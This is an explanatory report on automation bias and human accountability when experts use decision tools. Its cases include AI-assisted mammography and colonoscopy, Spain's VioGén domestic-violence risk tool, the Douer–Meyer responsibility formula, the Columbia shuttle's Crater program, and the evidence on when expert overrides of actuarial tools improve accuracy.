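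In Skitka's report, students with the aid did better overall, although the abstract of the 1999 paper reports that unaided participants outperformed them. Over all 100 events, students with the aid gave 88.67 correct responses and those without it gave 83.68. The unaided students did better only on the events the aid got wrong. The figures imply that students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than the others on the 88 events it handled properly, and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on about a fifth of events and people trusted it as much as before.

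### How often experts follow wrong advice

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research on this bias, focusing on health care. Most studies showed that people performed better overall with decision support, but researchers often failed to recognise the new errors the tools could introduce. The review's most quoted figure is that wrong advice raises the risk of a commission error by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if unaided doctors got a certain kind of case wrong 20% of the time, doctors given wrong advice would get it wrong about 25% of the time.

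Some later experiments seem to show much larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

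| Radiologists | Average experience of mammography | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last two columns don't measure how much harm wrong advice does, because the study had no comparison with radiologists working without AI. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists therefore combines the help they got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If they would have got 60% of the mammograms right alone, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. If they would have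 got only 40% right alone, the gain was about 40 points and the loss about 20. Part of the gap could also arise because the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be harder.

The comparison shows that the suggestion strongly influenced what radiologists at every level wrote down, and that the very experienced ones resisted it best. When the suggestion was right, people with five months' experience scored almost as well as people with nearly 11 years, so a supervisor who saw only those cases could not have told the two groups apart.

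In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often radiologists make mistakes in practice.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers in Britain examined 60 cases without AI, then examined the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Half of the readers had at least 14 years' experience. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. On these cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% without the tool and 39% with it. This is strong evidence of omission errors among experts, since the same people had caught many of the same cancers without help.

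Eye-tracking cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers the tool had missed, their eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. This difference is small compared with the large fall in detection. Perhaps the readers saw roughly the same things with AI as without it, but were more willing to dismiss what the tool had not marked.

The tool's false alarms did not make these readers less accurate. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had marked as suspicious, their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% when they used it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when working alone, but only two did with AI. The tool had given its three marks on this image scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured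 them. However, the study had only ten readers, and the researchers had chosen the 60 cases so that the tool was wrong in 28 of them.

Less experienced readers of medical scans seem to be misled by AI false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) in 20 scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

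Doctors treating real patients also sometimes accept wrong output. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart traces that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

### Language models, explanations and experience

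A large language model can generate fluent, confident reasons for whatever it recommends. These reasons might make wrong advice easier to catch or more persuasive.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 doctors training in radiology on 15 fictional breast cases written by a version of GPT-4. Each case described the images in words and gave an AI estimate of cancer risk. For each case, a doctor saw either an estimate that experts agreed with or one that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, typically by about 40 percentage points.

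Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For cancers, the figure fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was misleadingly low. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with sound ones (90.7%). Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the junior residents.

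This experiment had no group without AI either, so it cannot separate the harm of wrong estimates from the help of right ones. Experience also appeared to protect more here than in the mammography experiments. This may be because the cases were written. Somebody had already found and described the abnormality, so a trained resident could work out the answer from the text and see that the estimate didn't fit. A radiologist looking at an image has to find the abnormality first, and the British readers often failed to do so when the tool had not marked it.

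Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in using AI. Some could consult unaltered advice from a language model, while others could consult advice that the researchers had altered to include serious errors in three of six cases. The physicians with the altered advice reasoned less accurately. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether these physicians would have done even worse without it.

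In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that automation bias comes less from a special trust in computers than from the way people ordinarily take advice when they are unsure. However, a faulty tool has a wider reach than a mistaken colleague because it can mislead staff at every hospital that bought it, not just one department.

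Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that explanations, which designers often hope will solve this problem, do not consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. One reason, according to Sánchez, is that many explanations of data-driven tools are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction, and two such methods can contradict each other about the same output. MYCIN, by contrast, displayed the rules it was actually applying, so an expert who found a fault in the explanation had found a fault in the reasoning. Experts cannot test a tool's reasoning this way when the explanation merely sounds right.

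Liu and colleagues report that people also defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on an image in seconds, but checking a diagnosis that a language model has argued for takes about as much work as making one. Sánchez hypothesises that this may explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. But doctors don't simply copy language models. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis he found, 50 physicians gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, although the model alone did much better than they did.

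### The benefits at ordinary error rates

Researchers who study wrong advice have to supply plenty of it, so their experiments contain far more errors than a well-tested tool makes. To learn whether a tool leaves patients better or worse off, researchers need to count outcomes under normal conditions instead.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compared screening with and without AI support in about 106,000 women in the Swedish breast screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

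Radiologists with AI found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) at screening, while those without it found 262 of 355 (73.8%). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring noticeably more false alarms. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) adds that the mammogram-reading workload fell by 44%, which implies that most women in the AI group had one radiologist read their mammogram instead of two.

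The remaining cancers were found between screenings. There were 82 of these interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but omission errors should show up in these numbers. If radiologists had largely stopped searching wherever the AI flagged nothing, many of the cancers they missed should have been among the AI group's interval cancers. The trial could not identify individual cancers that a radiologist overlooked for this reason. There were probably some, but evidently too few to cancel out the benefit.

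The trial's results may not generalise widely because it tested one AI system in one country. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so it provides little evidence about the beginners who did worst in the experiments. Sánchez notes that it did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). Finding more of those cancers would raise the percentage detected without helping anyone. The trial also changed both the radiologist's information and the number of radiologists, so it tested the whole arrangement more than AI's effect on one person's judgement.

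Another eye-tracking experiment suggests that the benefit and the bias have a common source. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and were more accurate with AI than without it. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This helps when the cancer is in a flagged area, but when it is elsewhere, the radiologist spends less time on the area that contains it.

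Older kinds of decision support have a similarly mixed record. Goddard's doctoral thesis on prescribing cites a review in which computerised advice on drug doses cut the risk of a toxic dose by more than half. The evidence it cites for diagnostic tools is weaker. These tools improved doctors' performance in four of ten trials, and none of the five trials that measured patient outcomes found an improvement.

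### Does long use wear away skill?

An expert can only catch a tool's mistakes if she could have made the judgement without it. If years of assistance erode that ability, which researchers call deskilling, her review may work when a hospital introduces the tool but gradually stop catching mistakes, and nobody could tell from her signature.

The direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that marks possible adenomas on the live video clearly helps doctors find them. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of whether the results of colonoscopies without AI changed after doctors had started using it.

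A study at four centres in Poland compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI tool and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

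A drop of a fifth in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study can't establish that because patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods. Once a centre has AI, the patients whom doctors still examine without it may differ from earlier patients, perhaps with fewer adenomas to find. Detection rates may also vary with the season, or have been falling already. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, and they may have got used to prompts and searched less hard without them. They could probably correct that habit faster than they could relearn a skill, but the study didn't follow them for long enough to find out.

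Sánchez searched four databases, most recently in August 2026, and found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI. By contrast, in the older experiment in Leeds, the computer's feedback improved doctors' unaided diagnoses for as long as the feedback continued.

Trainees could face a different problem, which Liu and colleagues call "never-skilling". A doctor who has AI from the first day may never build the knowledge that an older colleague risks losing. A toxicologist who had learned the job by reviewing programs' predictions might not have known enough chemistry to be suspicious of the reactive fluorine compound. Sánchez's search found no study that had measured this in trainee doctors.

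## How much of an assisted judgement is the expert's own?

The experiments on automation bias could show how far a tool moved people's decisions because the researchers knew the right answers. Organisations that use such tools every day often have only the rate at which the expert's decision matches the output. In Spain, police use a tool called VioGén to rate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. A much-repeated statistic holds that officers keep the tool's rating 95% of the time.

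### Thirty-five questions and a risk level

Spain's interior ministry launched VioGén in 2007. When a woman reports abuse, an officer interviews her, gathers any other evidence and fills in a form. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, the form has 35 questions about the violence itself, the man's mental health and access to weapons, and whether the woman has left him or is thinking of it. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, describes the risk calculation as a weighted sum of the answers. The developers looked for factors associated with repeat violence in past cases, so VioGén is a simple data-driven tool.

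Until 2025 the sum produced one of five risk levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. Police guarded women at extreme risk around the clock. An officer followed up within a week at high risk and within 30 days at medium risk. Women with lower ratings mostly got follow-up calls. In January 2025 a woman named Lina, in the seaside town of Benalmádena, received a medium rating. Three weeks later, before her follow-up was due, she died in a fire that her former partner allegedly started.

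The officer does not have to accept the rating. AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026) explains that the officer in charge can raise it because of signs the form does not capture. Eticas also mentions only raising the rating, not lowering it. According to *Quién carga con la prueba*, the officer must tell the woman her rating and the main reasons for it. Of the women Eticas interviewed for its audit, 35% knew their rating.

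People who never met the woman also receive the rating. A 2024 New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star, describes the case of Stefany González Escarraman, whose husband had punched and choked her in 2016. VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's clean record. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. Other judges give the rating less weight. One in Málaga told the BBC she sometimes grants orders to women with negligible or low ratings.

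### Where the 95% comes from

Spanish officials gave the 95% figure to the New York Times. Eticas presents it as a finding of its audit, and *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) credits it to Eticas, but the BBC traces it to a 2014 study. The figure therefore describes officers who used an earlier version of the form more than a decade ago, and it doesn't measure what officers do now. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers about how police use the tool, because researchers haven't done the studies.

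Eticas concludes from the agreement rate that the decision is being left to an algorithm. Sanz Gallardo argues similarly that the recommendation becomes a concealed decision. Officers see a closed category before they have settled on a view, they are short of time, and each category already has police measures attached. These are plausible reasons to expect officers to defer, but the agreement rate can't confirm them.

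### The women who were killed

The New York Times also looked at cases in which women assessed by VioGén were later killed by partners or former partners. Reports that a Spanish judicial body published almost every year from 2010 to 2022 included the ratings of 98 such women. VioGén had rated 55 of them (56%) as negligible or low risk.

According to a separate government figure, 247 women have been killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. The ministry declined to disclose their ratings. Sanz Gallardo's article conflates the two figures and reports that 55 of 247 women had low or negligible ratings. That would be 22%, which makes the tool look much better than the evidence does, although the article is otherwise highly critical of it.

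In 2024, about 83% of active VioGén cases were rated below medium, indicating little risk. If the ratings were unrelated to danger, about 83% of the women killed should also have had such ratings, but the actual share was 56%. On these numbers, a woman rated medium or above was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman rated lower, even though police were protecting her more. This estimate is rough because it compares one year's cases with killings from 13 years. It suggests that VioGén distinguishes higher from lower risk to some degree but still gives low ratings to many women in mortal danger.

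The ministry argues that killings are too rare to predict well. By its count, about 0.03% of the 814,000 women in the system were killed after an assessment. It adds that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner. It also says repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, but without a comparison group, it's impossible to tell how much VioGén contributed to that fall.

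### The reform and the dispute over an audit

The ministry overhauled the system in January 2025 through the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The new version, VioGén 2, no longer has a negligible risk level. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), another New York Times reprint, reports that officers must also enter more information and that some women get personal protection plans. Officials described the changes as a long-planned update.

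A year later, in January 2026, a 33-year-old woman was murdered in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga. La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026) reported that her rating had been low. In the same week, El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) reported that the ministry would drop some questions that no longer predict violence and add new ones on digital abuse, assaults during pregnancy, threats to kill children and attempted strangulation. Juan José López Ossorio, a ministry psychologist who helped create VioGén, called strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence where there has been physical violence. González Escarraman's husband had choked her, so an officer who knew this in 2016 would have had good reason to raise her rating.

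The new model is not yet in use. According to RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026), ministry sources said on 1 December 2026 that it was still in development. Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the next government will have to introduce it.

Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. In 2018 Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential internal audit, which the ministry did not take up. Eticas then audited the tool from outside, using interviews with survivors and public records. It counted 71 women killed between 2003 and 2021 who had reported abuse but had not received a rating that brought police protection, although the count begins four years before VioGén existed. López Ossorio dismissed the audit because Eticas had no access to VioGén's data. That is a fair criticism of the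 results, but the ministry withheld the data. He also fears that an external audit could endanger the women on file and compromise VioGén's procedures.

A team at Miguel Hernández University in Elche is now validating and recalibrating the tool under contract, according to El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026). The team's director says the ministry's one red line is that an algorithm cannot decide alone. The ministry chose the team and will decide what to do with its findings, so the work falls short of the independent audit that critics want.

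### What an agreement rate can show

Even if the 95% figure were current, we could not tell from it whether officers defer to the tool. The same figure could arise if the officers and the tool were both usually right and so reached the same view.

Some of the agreement would also arise by chance, because most cases get the same rating. El Español's *Casi siete mujeres al día entran en el sistema VioGén en Málaga* (2026) reports that one province had 5,070 active cases at the end of October 2026, of which 4,504 were at low risk, 537 at medium, 28 at high and one at extreme. If an officer and a tool each assigned levels at random in these proportions, independently of each other, they would still agree in 80% of cases.

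It would help to know which of a tool's outputs experts change. The FDA scientists who assessed drug impurities kept nearly all of the programs' clear predictions but changed most of the indeterminate ones. Simple deference would not produce this pattern. VioGén always returns a risk level, so it has no indeterminate results to compare. If officers can only raise its ratings, they automatically agree with every extreme rating and must keep any other rating they think is too high.

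An officer also shapes the rating before it appears. Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband had beaten her with a piece of wood. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. A police report notes that she was tired during questioning and wanted to go home. Her neighbours told the New York Times that the police had not interviewed them. More questions might have produced other answers and a higher rating, and the officer would then have agreed with that rating instead. An agreement rate does not measure this earlier work, which may be the most important part of what the officer does.

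### A formula for the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, have proposed a more exact measure of causal responsibility. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much uncertainty about the person's choice remains once the tool's output is known. Where the person makes the final decision, the formula is:

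Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the expert's choice, Y is the tool's output, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the expert always makes the same choice, the entropy is 0. If she chooses between two options equally often, it is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. If she picks one option more often than the other, it lies in between. In general, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the share of cases in which she makes choice x. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about her choice that remains once the output is known.

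The score ranges from 0, when the output completely determines the choice, to 1, when the output gives no information about it.

Take a tool that flags 20% of cases as dangerous, and an expert who departs from it in 5% of the flagged cases and 5% of the others. In 1,000 cases, her decisions look like this:

| | Expert decides "dangerous" | Expert decides "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the case | 190 | 10 | 200 |
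| Tool does not flag it | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The expert decides "dangerous" in 23% of cases, which gives H(X) = 0.778 bits. Once the tool's output is known, her choice is 95% predictable, so H(X|Y) is 0.286 bits. Her score is 0.286/0.778, or about 0.37.

Entropy gives rare choices disproportionate weight because they are the hardest to predict, so the score may seem high for someone who agrees with the tool 95% of the time. The score also depends on where the departures fall. If the expert could only raise ratings, as in VioGén, and made all 50 of her departures among the unflagged cases, she would score about 0.33 with the same agreement rate.

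The formula measures the expert's influence but not the quality of her judgement. She could have picked the 50 cases by rolling dice and still scored 0.37, and another expert who found 50 real mistakes in the same two groups would get the same score.

On Douer and Meyer's measure of a person's unique contribution, an expert who always did the opposite of what the tool recommended would score 0, since anyone who saw the output could predict her choice. An expert who worked through every case without looking at the tool and always reached the same answer as the tool would also score 0. The second score is right in the sense that she changed nothing, but it means the formula cannot separate deference from independent agreement any better than the agreement rate can. The formula would also attribute to the tool whatever the officer contributed through the answers on the form.

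The 2018 paper correctly expands H(X|Y) as H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the choice and the output together. The pair's second paper misprints this by subtracting H(X) instead, which would give 0.30 in the example above.

The 2018 paper applied the formula to a simulated weapon system in which a human operator makes the final decision on every target. If the tool was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, an ideal operator's score fell below 20%. If it was more than three times as good, the score was close to zero. Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human has any real effect. Their ideal operator is perfectly rational and knows exactly how accurate the tool is, whereas real operators seldom know this.

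### Two laboratory tests

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In the first of two experiments, 60 students played a factory inspector who accepts or rejects items. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer, though the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed the tool's verdict. Defective and sound items were hard to tell apart by length for half of the students and easier for the other half. Every student judged 100 items with a weak tool (right 69% of the time) and 100 with a strong one (right 87% of the time).

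| Student's task | Tool | Ideal score | Average actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |

As predicted, students had less influence when the tool was better and more when they were better themselves. The prediction failed badly when the task was hard and the tool was strong. Those students should have left nearly everything to it, but they overestimated their own ability, kept almost four times the ideal share of influence, and did worse than if they had copied the tool.

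The second experiment gave 30 students the hard task and two strong tools. One tool was set to weigh missed defects against false alarms in the same way as the students' scoring. The other was set to miss almost no defects, so it showed red for about 80% of items, and only about half of those were defective. The model predicted scores of 12% with the first tool and 73% with the second; the students' actual scores were 43% and 85%. A tool that raises the alarm too readily therefore leaves more of the decision to its user, even when it is good at telling defective items from sound ones.

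Across the six conditions, the predicted and actual averages correlated at 0.98. The model therefore puts the conditions in the right order, but its predictions were off by more than 30 points in two of them.

The students also rated their own contribution, and these ratings followed their actual scores closely. In the drone experiment too, participants who had no real choice felt less responsible. But the students' opinion of how good the tool was best explained how responsible they felt, and their actual influence mattered less. An expert who overestimates a tool may therefore feel less responsible than she is. The participants were mostly engineering students who learned after every item whether they had been right, whereas a police officer rating the risk to a threatened woman does not get this feedback.

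### A false alert in a dairy

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the formula to an Israeli cheese factory. Each of its 30 milk containers has a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports as empty a container that still holds milk. If the operator trusts that alert, the detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. He can climb a ladder and look first, but this takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right.

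Of all alerts, 99.975% are right. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about 90% of the time. Even when an operator believes that the container still has milk in it, an alert is right 99.775% of the time. Obeying it then costs about 11 shekels on average, and checking costs about 748. An ideal operator therefore always obeys, so the sensor determines what he does and his calculated responsibility is zero.

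His colleagues disagreed. The researchers gave them a scenario in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave similar answers. Only a fellow operator thought he bore little responsibility. In another scenario, the operator went to check the alert and found it was right. Most of the five thought he had acted properly, but three still held him responsible for the delay.

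Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five respondents make this an anecdote, but they suggest that managers may unjustly blame operators for trusting a reliable system. Still, the operator's colleagues had some grounds for their view of that morning. The shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours. On the study's figures, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%, and knowing about the refill would probably have put that chance far higher. The operator did not know, but he could have called the supervisor and asked. The calculated zero is an average over thousands of alerts, nearly all of them correct.

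### Judging a single decision

An inquiry into a death has to judge a single decision, so an average over many decisions is of little use. Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge this in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* and add two measures for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. It compares the probability of danger given all the evidence with the probabilities given only the tool's output and only the person's observations. The second rates how reasonable the action was by comparing its expected value with that of the best available option.

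In one example, a tool flags a case, and its output alone implies a 72% chance that the danger is real. The person's own observation alone implies a 1% chance. Together, they imply an 8% chance. The person overrules the tool, and the danger turns out to be real. By the measures used in this example, the person supplied 79% of the information and acted entirely reasonably, since such a decision would be expected to turn out badly 8% of the time.

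This comes closer to what an accountable expert has to defend, because it depends on what she knew and what she did with it, which an agreement rate or an average share of influence can't capture. But it requires numbers for how reliable the tool was, how strong her own evidence was and how bad each mistake would have been. The dairy could supply most of these. In Lobna Hemid's case, the police have not released even the assessment that produced her low rating.

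## When experts overrule a tool, are they right?

An override is an expert's recorded decision to depart from the tool's output. It is better evidence of independent judgement than an agreement rate like VioGén's, but the expert's judgement may still be worse than the tool's. In January 2003, engineers discounted a program's warning about damage to the space shuttle Columbia. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

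### Columbia and the Crater program

About 82 seconds after launch, a block of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing. Film showed the strike but not the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers from NASA and its contractors tried to work out whether the shuttle could survive the heat of re-entry. A Boeing engineer ran Crater, a program that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles on the shuttle's underside. It uses a single equation. For a given type of debris and tile, the predicted depth of the damage is proportional to:

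d × (L/d)^0.45 × (V − V*)^(2/3)

Here d and L are the diameter and length of the debris, V is its speed into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. Denser debris goes deeper, and a stronger or denser tile reduces the depth. Engineers had adapted the equation from a 1966 formula for tiny meteoroids and checked it by firing small projectiles at single tiles. The largest projectile was 3 cubic inches, because nobody believed anything bigger could hit the shuttle.

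The board's best estimate of the foam's volume was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that of the largest test projectile. The engineers thought at the time that the figure might be 640 times. The foam's speed and density were within the range for which Crater had been validated, but it was about 6 inches across and the limit was 2. The equation does not include this limit. For debris of a given shape and speed, the predicted depth grows in proportion to the width, so the program returns a figure for debris of any size.

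The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about using it for this strike. Boeing had just moved the work from California to Houston. This was the first mission on which the experienced California team did not oversee the work, and nobody asked that team for help.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this because they regarded Crater as "conservative", as it had predicted deeper damage than occurred in the tests. The equation also ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, and they concluded that the foam would have stopped there.

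Both reasons had some basis, but neither justified the conclusion. Crater was conservative for small projectiles, but its accuracy outside that range was unknown. The lower layer was strong, but no test had shown that it could stop a block of foam this size. Trusting the alarming figure would not have been justified either, because the tests did not support it. The team knew Crater's limits, so it should have treated the output as weak evidence in either direction and looked for something stronger.

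The fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which has reinforced carbon-carbon panels instead of tiles, so the accident did not prove Crater right about the tiles. The team used a similar formula for these panels, which engineers had checked in 1984 with small pieces of ice. It predicted that debris would penetrate a panel at angles above 15 degrees, and in the one scenario where the foam hit a panel, the angle was 21 degrees. The team reasoned that foam would not get through because it is less dense than ice. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody did a further analysis.

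The engineers did look for better evidence. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and NASA staff made three requests. The chair of the mission's management team stopped the effort after asking several managers, but not the engineers analysing the strike, whether they had a "requirement" for images. The engineers then heard that they needed to show a "mandatory" need, which they could hardly do without the pictures.

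Their doubts received even less attention as the analysis moved up the organisation. They titled one slide with the claim that the test data indicated conservatism, and mentioned the difference in size only at the bottom. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a 40-minute briefing for the managers who supported the mission became a three-minute item at the management team's meeting. The manager who presented it mentioned uncertainty about the size of the debris and where it had hit, but not that Crater had never been tested on anything like it. Those at the meeting treated the damage as a repair job for after landing, and the official minutes did not mention the strike.

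### Experts against formulas

The engineers had assumed their judgement could improve on a formula. Psychologists had been testing that assumption since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as who would reoffend or do well in training. In nearly all of them, the rules did at least as well as the clinicians. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians were clearly better in only 6–16% of the studies, and they did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

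One likely reason is that a formula gives each fact the same weight every time, while people are inconsistent and overrate vivid details. A 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, as summarised by Palo Alto University, also found that structured tools for assessing offenders' risk predict better than unstructured judgement. But these tools still make many mistakes. According to the same summary, only 41% of the people whom tools for violent offending classed as high risk went on to commit violence.

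Meehl himself described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the clinician should ignore its prediction. Supporters of overrides make a similar argument about young offenders. *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument* gives their examples of what a tool may leave out, such as a young person's behaviour towards officials or history of abuse by parents.

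Many tools for assessing offenders let staff change the risk level, which *Betting Against the Odds* describes as a compromise between the statistical and clinical approaches. Staff don't seem to reserve this power for exceptional cases. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) used records of 40,539 people assessed in Ontario. Staff had overridden the tool in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

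*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) found the same pattern across 21 studies of eight tools. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Among people whose ratings staff had changed, the AUC fell from 0.674 before the override to 0.593 after it.

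This is fairly direct evidence against the overrides, because it compares two ratings of the same people. However, it may overstate the harm. A person whose rating is raised may get closer supervision and therefore reoffend less, which would make a correct override look like a mistake.

### When an override helps

Suppose a tool gives one of two answers, "safe" or "dangerous". Overriding a wrong answer then corrects it, and overriding a right answer creates an error. Let e be the share of the tool's answers that are wrong, h the share of wrong answers that the expert overrides, and f the share of right answers that she overrides. Her overrides reduce the number of errors only if:

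e × h > (1 − e) × f

This is the same as h/f > (1 − e)/e. If she overrides at random, h and f are equal, and her overrides make the results worse whenever the tool is right more than half the time. So she has to detect the tool's errors better than chance, and much better if the tool is good. To improve on a tool that is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

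In the following example, a tool judges 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Two experts each override it 80 times.

| | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Errors remaining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90% |
| First expert | 60 | 20 | 60 | 94% |
| Second expert | 20 | 60 | 140 | 86% |
| Random overrides | 8 | 72 | 164 | 83.6% |

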